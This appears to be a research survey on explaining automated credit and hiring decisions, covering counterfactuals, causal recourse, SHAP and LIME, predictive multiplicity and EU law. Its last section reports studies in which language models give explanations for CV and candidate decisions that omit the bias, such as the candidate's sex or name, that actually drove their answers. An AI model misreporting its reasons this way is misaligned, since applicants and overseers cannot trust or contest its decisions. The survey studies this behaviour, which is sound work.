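Correct causal advice can still mislead people if it leaves out its conditions. Beckers gives an example with nearly the same lender, in which a prospective applicant is told that a salary of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 are enough. This is true, because savings then come to $40,000 and the total to $250,000. But the applicant concludes that there is no need to keep so much in the bank, spends $20,000, and is refused.

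Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a pair consisting of the values that guarantee the result and the variables that nobody may interfere with, in this case the savings. As long as people leave those variables alone, the result follows, whatever values the remaining variables take. If no variable between the listed values and the result has to be left alone, the definition comes close to the sufficient reasons used in logic-based methods.

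A counterfactual explanation, in Beckers's sense, compares two values of the same variable. The actual value must help guarantee the actual result, and the alternative must help guarantee a different one. The explanation must also state which variables are held at their present values and which are left free to change. In the example above, the applicant with $75,000 needs $100,000 if the balance is held fixed, but only $85,000 if it is left to grow. At the invented bank, an income of 30 rather than 44 explains the refusal, provided that debt stays at six and years in the job stay at two, which they would not if the applicant took the new job.

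Sometimes no short counterfactual explanation exists because the result would have been the same anyway. Beckers's definition of an actual cause covers these cases. It starts from a sufficient explanation with no unnecessary parts. A value in that explanation, rather than some alternative value, is an actual cause if replacing it with the alternative would not give an explanation that is at least as good. For example, an applicant with savings earns $250,000, which is enough to get a loan even without the savings. With a salary of $200,000, the applicant would still get the loan, but only because of their savings. The higher salary is therefore an actual cause of the approval, although the approval did not depend on it. This is useful to know for anyone thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

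The definition also matters for discrimination. In another of Beckers's examples, a firm hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects every religious candidate and, according to the equations, Cindy rejects every non-religious one. Changing a candidate's religion never changes the result, so a counterfactual test does not detect the discrimination, even though religion caused every rejection. A candidate who received only a counterfactual explanation would not learn that religion was the cause.

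Beckers assumes a perfectly known causal model with no randomness, so his definitions specify what an explanation should contain but not how to produce one. He also proves that when inputs do not affect one another, the different kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, as are the different kinds of counterfactual dependence. A method that assumes independent inputs therefore cannot distinguish between the kinds of sufficiency or between the kinds of dependence.

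### Advice when the causal model is uncertain

A bank may know which variables affect which without knowing the equations that relate them. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), which builds on *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), shows that this is enough to estimate an action's average effect among people who share the characteristics it does not affect, such as a postcode. The estimate is less specific to the individual than Pearl's three steps allow, and it is reliable only if no hidden factor influences several of the variables.

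The bank could easily get the causal links wrong if it relied on its own records. Employees who stay in a job for a long time often get raises, so among the bank's customers higher incomes may go with more years in the job. If this applicant changed employer to earn more, their income would rise but their years in the job would restart at zero.

Another option is to look for advice that works under every plausible assumption. An income of 52 would get the applicant her loan whether she changes jobs (a score of 20) or gets a raise where she is (a score of 24). This advice is safe, but if her employer agrees to the raise, she needs 8,000 euros less. She could also take the new job and wait. If her debt stays the same, an income of 48 would be enough after one year and 44 after two. She probably knows better than the bank which of these options she can manage.

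*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for complex models, a counterfactual should come with a card stating when it holds. In its example, a 32-year-old applicant learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to earn more and save for two years. By then her age and income will have changed too, and the model may refuse her because of those changes.

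Günther and colleagues give a sample card for a model trained on German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutsche Mark. According to the card, larger savings would also work, the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision. A bank can produce such a card from its scoring model alone. The card lists other changes that could matter, without predicting which will occur when the applicant acts. Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work. None of the explanations in Röber and colleagues' experiment helped people predict a model's output, so applicants may not understand the cards.

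### Gaming the model and really improving

An applicant with an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 6 scores 14. If she borrows 6,000 euros from her brother and pays off the recorded debt, her score rises to 20 and the bank approves the loan, but she still owes the same amount and is no more likely to repay.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an action gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome the model is meant to predict, and improvement if it makes that outcome better. Karimi and colleagues' method does not distinguish between the two, because it looks for any manageable action that leads to approval.

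König and colleagues' method, improvement-focused causal recourse, changes the goal of the search:

choose the action a with the lowest cost, such that P(Y = 1 after a, given the person's facts) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means the person really is qualified, for instance able to repay, and γ (gamma) is how confident the adviser wants to be. Only actions on causes of Y can meet this condition. If an action meets it, approval should follow as long as the model's predictions are accurate for people after they have acted. For such a model, König and colleagues prove that the chance of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the predicted probability needed for approval. If γ is 0.95 and t is 0.5, the chance is at least 90%.

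The researchers tested the method on four simulated datasets, some modelled on real ones, and assumed throughout that the causal knowledge it used was correct. In the three datasets where gaming was easy, counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse improved almost nobody's real situation. For programmers, the advice from both was only to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The new method's advice was to get a degree or more experience. This took more effort to follow, but it nearly always still worked when the researchers replaced the model with an equally accurate one.

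Improvement is the right goal only if the person actually falls short. The nurse with fifteen years at another hospital may already be a reliable borrower whom the formula scores too low. If so, advising her to become more creditworthy would treat the bank's mistake as hers, and she would do better to contest the decision. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable.

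### Advice that fails after retraining

Companies regularly retrain their models on new data, which will include people who followed earlier advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied whether the advice still works after retraining. They call advice performatively valid if, among people who have followed it, the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted.

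In their example, a company learns that good software engineers tend to have a master's degree or a busy GitHub profile. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, whereas GitHub activity is mainly an effect of being able to program, and tools exist that fake it. If many rejected applicants use them, the activity no longer indicates skill, the next model gives it no weight, and the applicants have wasted their time. Much the same could happen at the bank if staying in a job is only a sign of reliability, because people who stay because the bank told them to will weaken the link between staying and repayment.

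König and colleagues proved that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail in this way for only two reasons. Either it tells people to change an effect of the target, or the model or the advice already relied on such an effect. In a simulation based on real college grades, acceptance of people who had followed counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It did not change for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The simulation deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so it shows how large the fall can be but does not predict the fall at a typical lender.

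Even advice to get a degree can fail. In a constructed example, 55% of the people who already have a degree are qualified. The company rejects only people who have no degree and little autonomy, a trait that is not recorded. If all the rejected people get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with a degree. A full causal model would have predicted the 18% in advance, whereas a prediction based on the average effect across the population would be 55%.

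*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling how advice and retraining affect each other. Advice that ignored causal structure led to large, misdirected changes in behaviour, while accounting for it reduced the incentive to game the model, including on real credit data. Lenders therefore have their own reason to consider causes, because gaming makes their predictions worse.

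### Knowledge of the model or of the world

No EU rule on explanations expressly requires causal knowledge of the world. The GDPR and AI Act provisions quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concern the logic of the processing, the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The "envisaged consequences" mentioned in the GDPR are those of the processing, not those of a job the applicant might take next year. When the Court of Justice referred to variations in the personal data, it was describing how they would have changed the result, which a bank can find out from its model.

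Mahale reads Article 86 of the AI Act even more narrowly, as covering the system's role and the substance of the decision but not how the system produced its output. In Mahale's view, Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring a search for causes, because it makes providers investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, providers must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Even once the postponed duties to keep technical records apply, the Act sets no minimum content for a credit-scoring system's logs. A bank might therefore be unable to reconstruct which part of a complicated system caused a refusal, let alone predict how a new job would affect the applicant's result.

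One reason to limit the duty to knowledge of the model is that the explanation is meant to help people contest decisions. Correcting a clerk's typing error changes no other fact about the applicant, so a causal model of the applicant's life would not help. Advice based on such a model could even distract from the grounds for a challenge. König and colleagues give the example of someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Improvement-focused advice might tell this person to get vaccinated, when they need to know that the model used their country of origin. König and colleagues therefore recommend additional explanations for people who want to contest a decision.

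Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues for requiring more. He says that a right to an explanation achieves little unless consumers can act on what they learn, and that the output of technical explanation methods "does not map directly to causality". For credit, he relies on the consumer credit directive, which he thinks displaces Article 86 entirely. Mahale, however, treats credit scoring as clearly within that article. The directive covers the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic, and Górski concludes that an explanation must include its social, legal and procedural context.

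That is a good argument for more useful letters, but it does not establish a duty to predict what an applicant's actions would cause. The directive refers to the effects of the processing on the decision. A duty to forecast the effects of a job change would also create the privacy problem that Barocas and colleagues raise.

Contesting a decision can still require some knowledge of the world. Górski cites data protection guidelines under which a controller should explain why it considers each category of data pertinent. To justify counting years in the job, the bank needs evidence that they are related to repayment, and a statistical link may satisfy the guidelines. The parent returning to work could reply that a short time in a job does not make anyone less able to repay, and causal evidence would help settle that dispute.

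A bank that chooses to give advice has a stronger responsibility to state the conditions, because the information it owes the applicant has to be clear and intelligible. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply explanation cards under Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires them to help deployers interpret a system's output, and that deployers could use the cards to write explanations under Article 86. For the invented bank, one more sentence would be enough: "If you change jobs, your years in the job start again at zero, and you would need an income of 52." The bank can write this using only its own formula and the common knowledge that a new job starts at zero years.

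## Feature scores, sufficient reasons and interpretable models

A refused applicant may want to know what counted against her before she asks what to change. Feature attribution assigns each input a numerical share of the model's output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players.

### Dividing up a score

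A Shapley value compares the applicant with a reference, such as someone the bank approved. The bank starts with the reference's facts and swaps in the applicant's one at a time, running the model after each swap. Suppose the reference has an income of 40, five years in the job and a debt of 4, which gives a score of 26. Swapping in the applicant's income of 30 lowers the score by five points, her two years in the job by six, and her debt of 6 by two. These contributions add up to 13 points, the gap between 26 and her own score of 13.

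The order of the swaps makes no difference to this formula, but it does when inputs interact. Suppose the bank also took four points off anyone with both an income under 35 and less than three years in the job. If her income goes in before her years, the deduction appears with the years, which then cost ten points. In the opposite order, it appears with the income, which then costs nine. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

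contribution of an input = average over all orders of (score just after swapping it in − score just before)

Income gets −7 and years in the job −8, so each bears half of the deduction.

The number of model runs doubles with each added input, from 64 for six inputs to more than a million for twenty, so SHAP has faster versions. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, and Tree SHAP, which works with decision trees. SHAP usually compares a person's output with the average output for a population instead of with one reference.

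### Two references, two main reasons

The choice of reference can change which input appears to matter most.

| Input | Applicant | Contribution against income 40, five years, debt 4 | Contribution against income 44, two years, debt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | −5 | −7 |
| Years in job | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Debt | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | −13 (from 26 to 13) | −9 (from 22 to 13) |

Both sets of contributions are arithmetically correct and describe the same person and model. Her short time in the job counted most against her when she was compared with someone who had five years in it, but did not count at all when she was compared with someone who also had two. If a clerk had typed two years instead of six, the comparison with the two-year employee would give her no reason to check that figure. The same thing happens in neural networks. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in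 Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant input can become irrelevant under another baseline, or reference.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. They drew one group at random and filled the other with the people the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching between the groups changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

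In one case, chosen because the change was so large, the applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. The random group also used 53% on average, so late payments accounted for the whole gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late too, but they used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the mathematics of Shapley values does not determine which group is the right one.

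*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a US bank's proposal to use Shapley values of this kind to select the reasons in its refusal letters. EU rules do not specify which reference a bank must use. A letter that says "your time in the job counted most against you" is incomplete unless it also states the reference, such as "compared with an applicant who has been in the job for five years".

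### LIME, and why methods disagree

LIME, the other common method, makes many small random changes to the applicant's facts and runs the model on each version. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the versions closest to her real facts most heavily, and the weights in that formula are the explanation. For the invented bank's model, LIME would recover 0.5 for income, 2 for years in the job and −1 for debt.

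Years in the job ranks first by size among these weights and income last. SHAP ranks income first and years last when the reference is the person with an income of 44 and two years in the job. The signs also differ, because LIME gives income a positive number when earning more raises the score, while SHAP gives it a negative one when the applicant earns less than the reference. LIME measures how steeply the score would change from her current position, and SHAP measures how far she is from the reference person. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) also found opposite signs for a shipment of medical test kits to Nigeria. In most of its models, the quantity shipped had a positive SHAP value and a negative LIME weight, and the paper explains that these do not contradict each other.

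Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and did so more on German loan data with 20 inputs than on criminal justice data with seven. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

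Newer measurements of how closely SHAP and LIME agree vary widely. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean the same order). LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a cloud-security study, the methods agreed on the three most influential inputs in 91.4% of 500 decisions. In most of the exceptions, two inputs mattered almost equally.

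The way a bank records its data can affect the feature scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping a numerical input into three bands shifted about 5% of the total SHAP attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bands, LIME's results changed no more than between two runs on identical data. The top of the ranking never changed, so a letter listing only the three main reasons would have stayed the same.

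According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same output against the same baseline. This partly answers Metikoš's complaint that different methods give contradictory accounts of one decision, because many of those accounts explain different outputs or use different baselines. His complaint that the controller selects the explanation remains unanswered, since a bank can choose the method and baseline that make its refusal look most reasonable without stating anything false.

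### Explanation cards for SHAP

People also read more into a SHAP value than it contains. Günther and colleagues, whose explanation card for counterfactuals states when the advice holds, designed one for SHAP too. In their example, a doctor uses a model to judge whether a 43-year-old patient has heart disease, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values, or that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older.

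Neither has to be true. In one of their cases, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction for the patient in question falls as age rises. This can happen because changing the age may also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. An input's SHAP value depends on that input alone only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each use one input. The invented bank's formula is additive, but Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect models in general to be.

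Their card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. Two lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when each of these patients' ages is varied. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge how a different age would change the prediction. If they are far apart, the card warns against using it this way. The researchers had already proved that SHAP values may reveal nothing reliable about a sufficiently complex model. They now show that the values become informative when accompanied by a region in which they hardly change.

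They concede that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual card and hope for simpler designs. For now, it suits a doctor or loan officer better than a refused applicant, who would probably learn more from a sentence naming the reference.

### Sufficient reasons

An applicant can also ask which facts were enough to decide the outcome. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input values that fixes the result whatever the other inputs are. At the invented bank, an income of 30 and two years in the job guarantee refusal, because even with no debt the score would be 15 + 4 − 0 = 19. Neither fact is enough alone, because an applicant with the same income and no debt would be approved with two and a half years in the job (15 + 5 − 0 = 20), and an applicant with the same two years would be approved with a high enough income.

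*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats such sets as answers to "Why?". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that computer scientists also call them abductive explanations or PI-explanations. It also cites a proof by Darwiche and Hirth that every decision has at least one sufficient reason if all the inputs are yes-or-no facts.

From the sufficient reason, this applicant can see that paying off her debt cannot help while her income and years in the job stay the same. She can also see that a mistake in the recorded debt could not have caused the refusal, so she needn't spend time disputing it. She could not learn either of these things from the statement "An income of 44 would have been enough."

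However, a sufficient reason does not show how much would have to change, which a counterfactual does. It can also mislead people who plan to change several things. For example, if her income rose to 32, clearing her debt would get her the loan. The two kinds of explanation are closely related, and *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) uses this duality in its analysis. Any change that gets her the loan has to alter at least one fact in every sufficient reason for the refusal, so a sufficient reason shows her which facts to consider changing.

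Huang and Marques-Silva use sufficient reasons to criticise Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They discuss a case in which one input belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and argue that there is no reason to mention it in an explanation. The applicant's debt is such an input, yet its Shapley value is −2 against both references. The objection is sound for an explanation of the refusal, but an explanation of the score of 13 should include the debt, because a lower debt would have raised the score.

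The sufficient reason would probably not be a legally sufficient explanation by itself, because the bank also used her debt, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to understand which of her data it used. A sufficient reason is also hard to confirm for a large model, because the bank has to show that no combination of values for the remaining inputs would change the result. The Anchors method instead tests random variations and produces short if-then rules that hold with high probability.

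### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to rank such methods by how well they fit the law. They chose ten methods that work with any model, each cited by at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, and rated them from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then checked them against the literature and changed every one.

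A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision of the Act requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name only inputs that influenced the output, miss none that did, stay stable under small changes and be short. These properties have full weight. Resistance to deliberate manipulation has half weight, and a complete account of the model's rationale has none. The score for a provision is the average of the three groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying their formula to their ratings gives these results for Article 86:

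| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by Shapley values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the information that providers must give deployers under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76).

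The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which involve at least as much judgement. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 for the two faithfulness properties, it would have dropped just below Anchors in the Article 86 ranking. SHAP's top rating also applies to exact Shapley values, not the approximations that large models often need. None of the properties covers the choice of reference.

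Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. Article 86 supports that caution, because the explanation it requires has to cover the decision's main elements and the part the AI system played in it. The applicant would not learn from any method in the table that the bank set the threshold at 20 or that a loan officer could add points. The ranking is more useful for choosing how to produce the part of the letter about the model.

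### Equally accurate models

Each of these methods explains whichever model the bank uses. Suppose the bank had trained three formulas, each with a threshold of 20, that were equally accurate on past borrowers.

| Formula | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × income + 2 × years − debt | 13 | Refusal |
| 0.7 × income − debt | 15 | Refusal, with no role for years in the job |
| 0.8 × income + 0.5 × years − 0.5 × debt | 22 | Approval |

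The bank could have used any of them. She gets the loan under one and is refused under the other two, for different reasons. The choice of model can therefore change the decision itself, unlike the choice among several true counterfactuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives examples of equally accurate models that make the same predictions but differ in which input matters, and of equally accurate models whose predictions conflict. Risk estimates can also differ when the yes-or-no answers match. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a case's estimated risk is 9.3% under one model and 40% under a competing model.

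Random details of training alone can change the reasons for a prediction. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 neural networks that differed only in random elements, such as their starting weights. They kept the networks with nearly the best accuracy and compared the inputs behind identical predictions. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap in those inputs. The data were spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for loan applicants.

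In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the problem for each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of comparably accurate models that disagree with the majority. If 70 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, the ratio is 0.3, and the highest possible value is 0.5. In their experiments, resampling the training data revealed many conflicts that did not appear when all the models were trained on the same sample. However, they treated any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy as comparable, a wider margin than most banks would use.

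They want providers to give deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for every affected person. They cite the Act's requirement that technical documentation include accuracy "for specific persons". But the Act requires such information in the instructions for deployers only "when appropriate", and the researchers accept that their proposal goes beyond deployers' current duties. A loan officer could still use the ratio to give the closest attention to applicants on whom the models disagree. The applicant probably has no right to the ratio under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", not of models the bank could have used.

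### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models instead of seeking better explanations of complex ones. Interpretable models, such as short formulas, small decision trees or lists of rules, can be read directly. Rudin reasoned that if a separate explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader cannot tell which.

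The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues, for example, write that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better than simpler ones. Lower accuracy would matter to applicants too, since lenders using a less accurate model refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data in table form with meaningful inputs, which describes most loan applications. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

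Work by Semenova and others, cited by Apicella and colleagues, supports Rudin by showing that if many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them can be simple. This does not guarantee a good simple model for every dataset, so a bank has to try building one to find out. Rudin suggested that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the best interpretable alternatives are. That seems better than a general rule in either direction, because the answer will differ between lenders.

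An interpretable model removes the doubt about whether an explanation matches the model, but the bank still has to decide what to tell the applicant. The invented bank's formula is as readable as a model can be, yet it still produced two different main reasons for one refusal. The bank can avoid this problem by sending the applicant the formula with her figures, because the formula is so short. It could not do that with a readable model of forty terms, and would again have to choose which reasons to give.

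Companies also object that anyone who can read a model can copy it. This is a serious concern for a credit agency that sells scores, because a competitor with the formula would no longer need to buy them. Rudin answers that the companies that profit from a secret model are not necessarily the ones harmed when it is wrong about someone. A readable model also does not have to be public. A bank could show all of it to its loan officers and the supervisory authority, and give each applicant only the part that concerns her. The objection is weaker still for a bank that uses its model only for its own lending, since it earns its money from loans rather than scores.

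## Explanations of decisions made with language models

The bank's model works on a fixed list of numbers, but job applications are mostly free text. An employer can give them to a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the employer's criteria, a job description and an applicant's CV, and the model replies "interview" or "reject". Annex III covers recruitment systems, so a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 86 once that article applies. She could also ask for one under the GDPR if no recruiter played a meaningful part in the decision. To find out why the model rejected her, the employer could change the CV and run the model again, or ask the model to explain its answer.

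### Why the earlier methods fit poorly

Finding the nearest counterfactual requires a measure of distance, and text has no obvious one. Deleting "not" from "I have not managed a team" changes one word but reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase of a CV may change every sentence without changing any facts. Feature attribution has a similar problem, because someone must first decide whether the inputs are words, sentences or entire job entries, and a word's effect depends on the words around it.

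The result is also harder to establish, because it can depend on the form of answer requested. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India. One model gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time. The missing qualifications would therefore explain a low score from this model, but not its yes-or-no answer.

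When the researchers presented two CVs together, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second than when it came first, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant may therefore have lost because of the order of the CVs, and no change to her own CV would reveal that.

An identical prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Roy and colleagues therefore ran each evaluation 20 times, even though they had set the models' randomness to zero. The statement "An income of 44 would have been enough" is either true or false of the bank's formula. But if a language model recommends an applicant in six runs out of 20, the employer can say only how a change would affect her chances of being recommended.

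### Prompt-counterfactuals

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts counterfactuals to text and to outputs that vary for the same prompt. An explanation consists of parts of the prompt whose removal makes some characteristic of the output rarer or weaker. In the first example, GPT-2, an early language model, was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and a second program rated how positive or negative each story was. The average was negative, although some stories were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, so that word is the explanation. Many stories were still negative, and a user who wanted almost none would have needed a different explanation.

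The user therefore has to choose a threshold and a score, such as an average or a percentage of runs.

1. Run the original prompt several times and score the outputs. Stop if the score does not exceed the threshold.
2. Mask one piece of the prompt, such as a word or a sentence, by replacing it with underscores. Run the new prompt the same number of times, and repeat this for every piece.
3. Keep each piece whose masking alone brings the score below the threshold. Each is an explanation.
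4. Try combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, and keep those that bring the score below the threshold. Skip any combination that contains an explanation already found.
5. Stop after a set number of explanations (five in the experiments) or when time runs out.

This avoids the problem of measuring distance, because an explanation counts as minimal if no part of it would be enough on its own, regardless of how much the meaning changes.

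In one case study, two small language models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged each story's political leaning. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote right-leaning stories in eight out of ten runs. Masking "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning stories to three with LLaMA. With OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to zero, but masking "to" also reduced it to one. An explanation that cites the word "to" may correctly describe how the model behaved, but nobody would accept it as a reason for the story's political leaning.

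Goethals and colleagues also tested whether the influential words they found had an effect in headlines they had not yet analysed. They selected the 100 headlines containing the most words from OLMo's 20 most influential. These headlines produced right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the influential words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%. For longer prompts they masked whole sentences, which would suit a CV better. Paraphrasing the sentences this identified lowered the stories' average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so the explanations added little in that test.

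The paper leaves CV screening to future work, but the method is easy to apply there. Since the model's reply is already "interview" or "reject", the employer can count rejections without a second program. The number of runs is a bigger obstacle. For a CV of 40 sentences and 20 runs per version, the first round takes 820 runs, and testing every pair of sentences takes another 15,600.

Using fewer runs makes false explanations likely. Suppose the model rejects an applicant 60% of the time, whichever sentence the employer masks. Ten runs will produce fewer than five rejections about one time in six, so an employer that tests 40 irrelevant sentences would find six or seven false explanations by chance. An employer should repeat the test on any sentence it plans to mention.

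Masking also shows only what counted against an applicant, but many applicants are rejected because their application lacks something. To find out whether database experience would have helped, the employer has to add a sentence about it to the application and run the model again.

*Thought Branches* (2025) takes another approach to variable outputs, using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. For each version of a CV for an IT job, the researchers collected 500 samples of a model's reasoning and the decisions that followed. For each CV, they grouped the reasoning sentences by meaning into 32 clusters and looked for clusters associated with a decision to interview. An employer could use this method to describe a typical run instead of relying on the reasoning from a single one.

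### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Asking the model for a counterfactual would take much less work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using seven models and simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first obtained each model's prediction for every possible combination of the inputs, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. Then they asked the model to alter a case to change its prediction, and checked the altered case in a fresh session. The fresh session matters because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the original answer in view strongly affects the new one.

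On the income task, 97% of the models' counterfactuals worked, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When asked what would make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 often described the largest house the data allowed, with the maximum area and number of rooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time. Rewording the prediction task 50 times did not fix most of the failures, so unstable predictions were not the main cause.

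An explanation that understates the change a rejected applicant needed would harm her more than one that overstates it. Telling her that ten more years of experience would have been enough is true but useless. If the employer wrongly tells her that one more year would have been enough, she may spend a year gaining that experience and still be rejected. Before writing to her, the employer can catch such errors by running the model on her CV with the extra year added.

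These models are from 2024 and 2025, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task. Training models for the task may help more than improving their general ability. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models became substantially better at predicting how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers after they were trained to do so.

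### Asking the model for its reasons

A model can also write a paragraph explaining why it rejected someone. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways such a paragraph can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

Their example of incompleteness comes from earlier work with GPT-3.5. The model compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. None of its explanations in either version gave sex as a reason. They cited skills and age instead, for example the younger woman's problem-solving skills in the first version and the older woman's age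 and experience in the second.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found a similar gap with matched CVs. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, changing only the name shifted three of the four models' suggested salaries by 1.2% to 1.5%. The name had no clear effect on how warmly or assertively the models worded their rationales, so someone who looked for bias by reading the rationales would have missed it.

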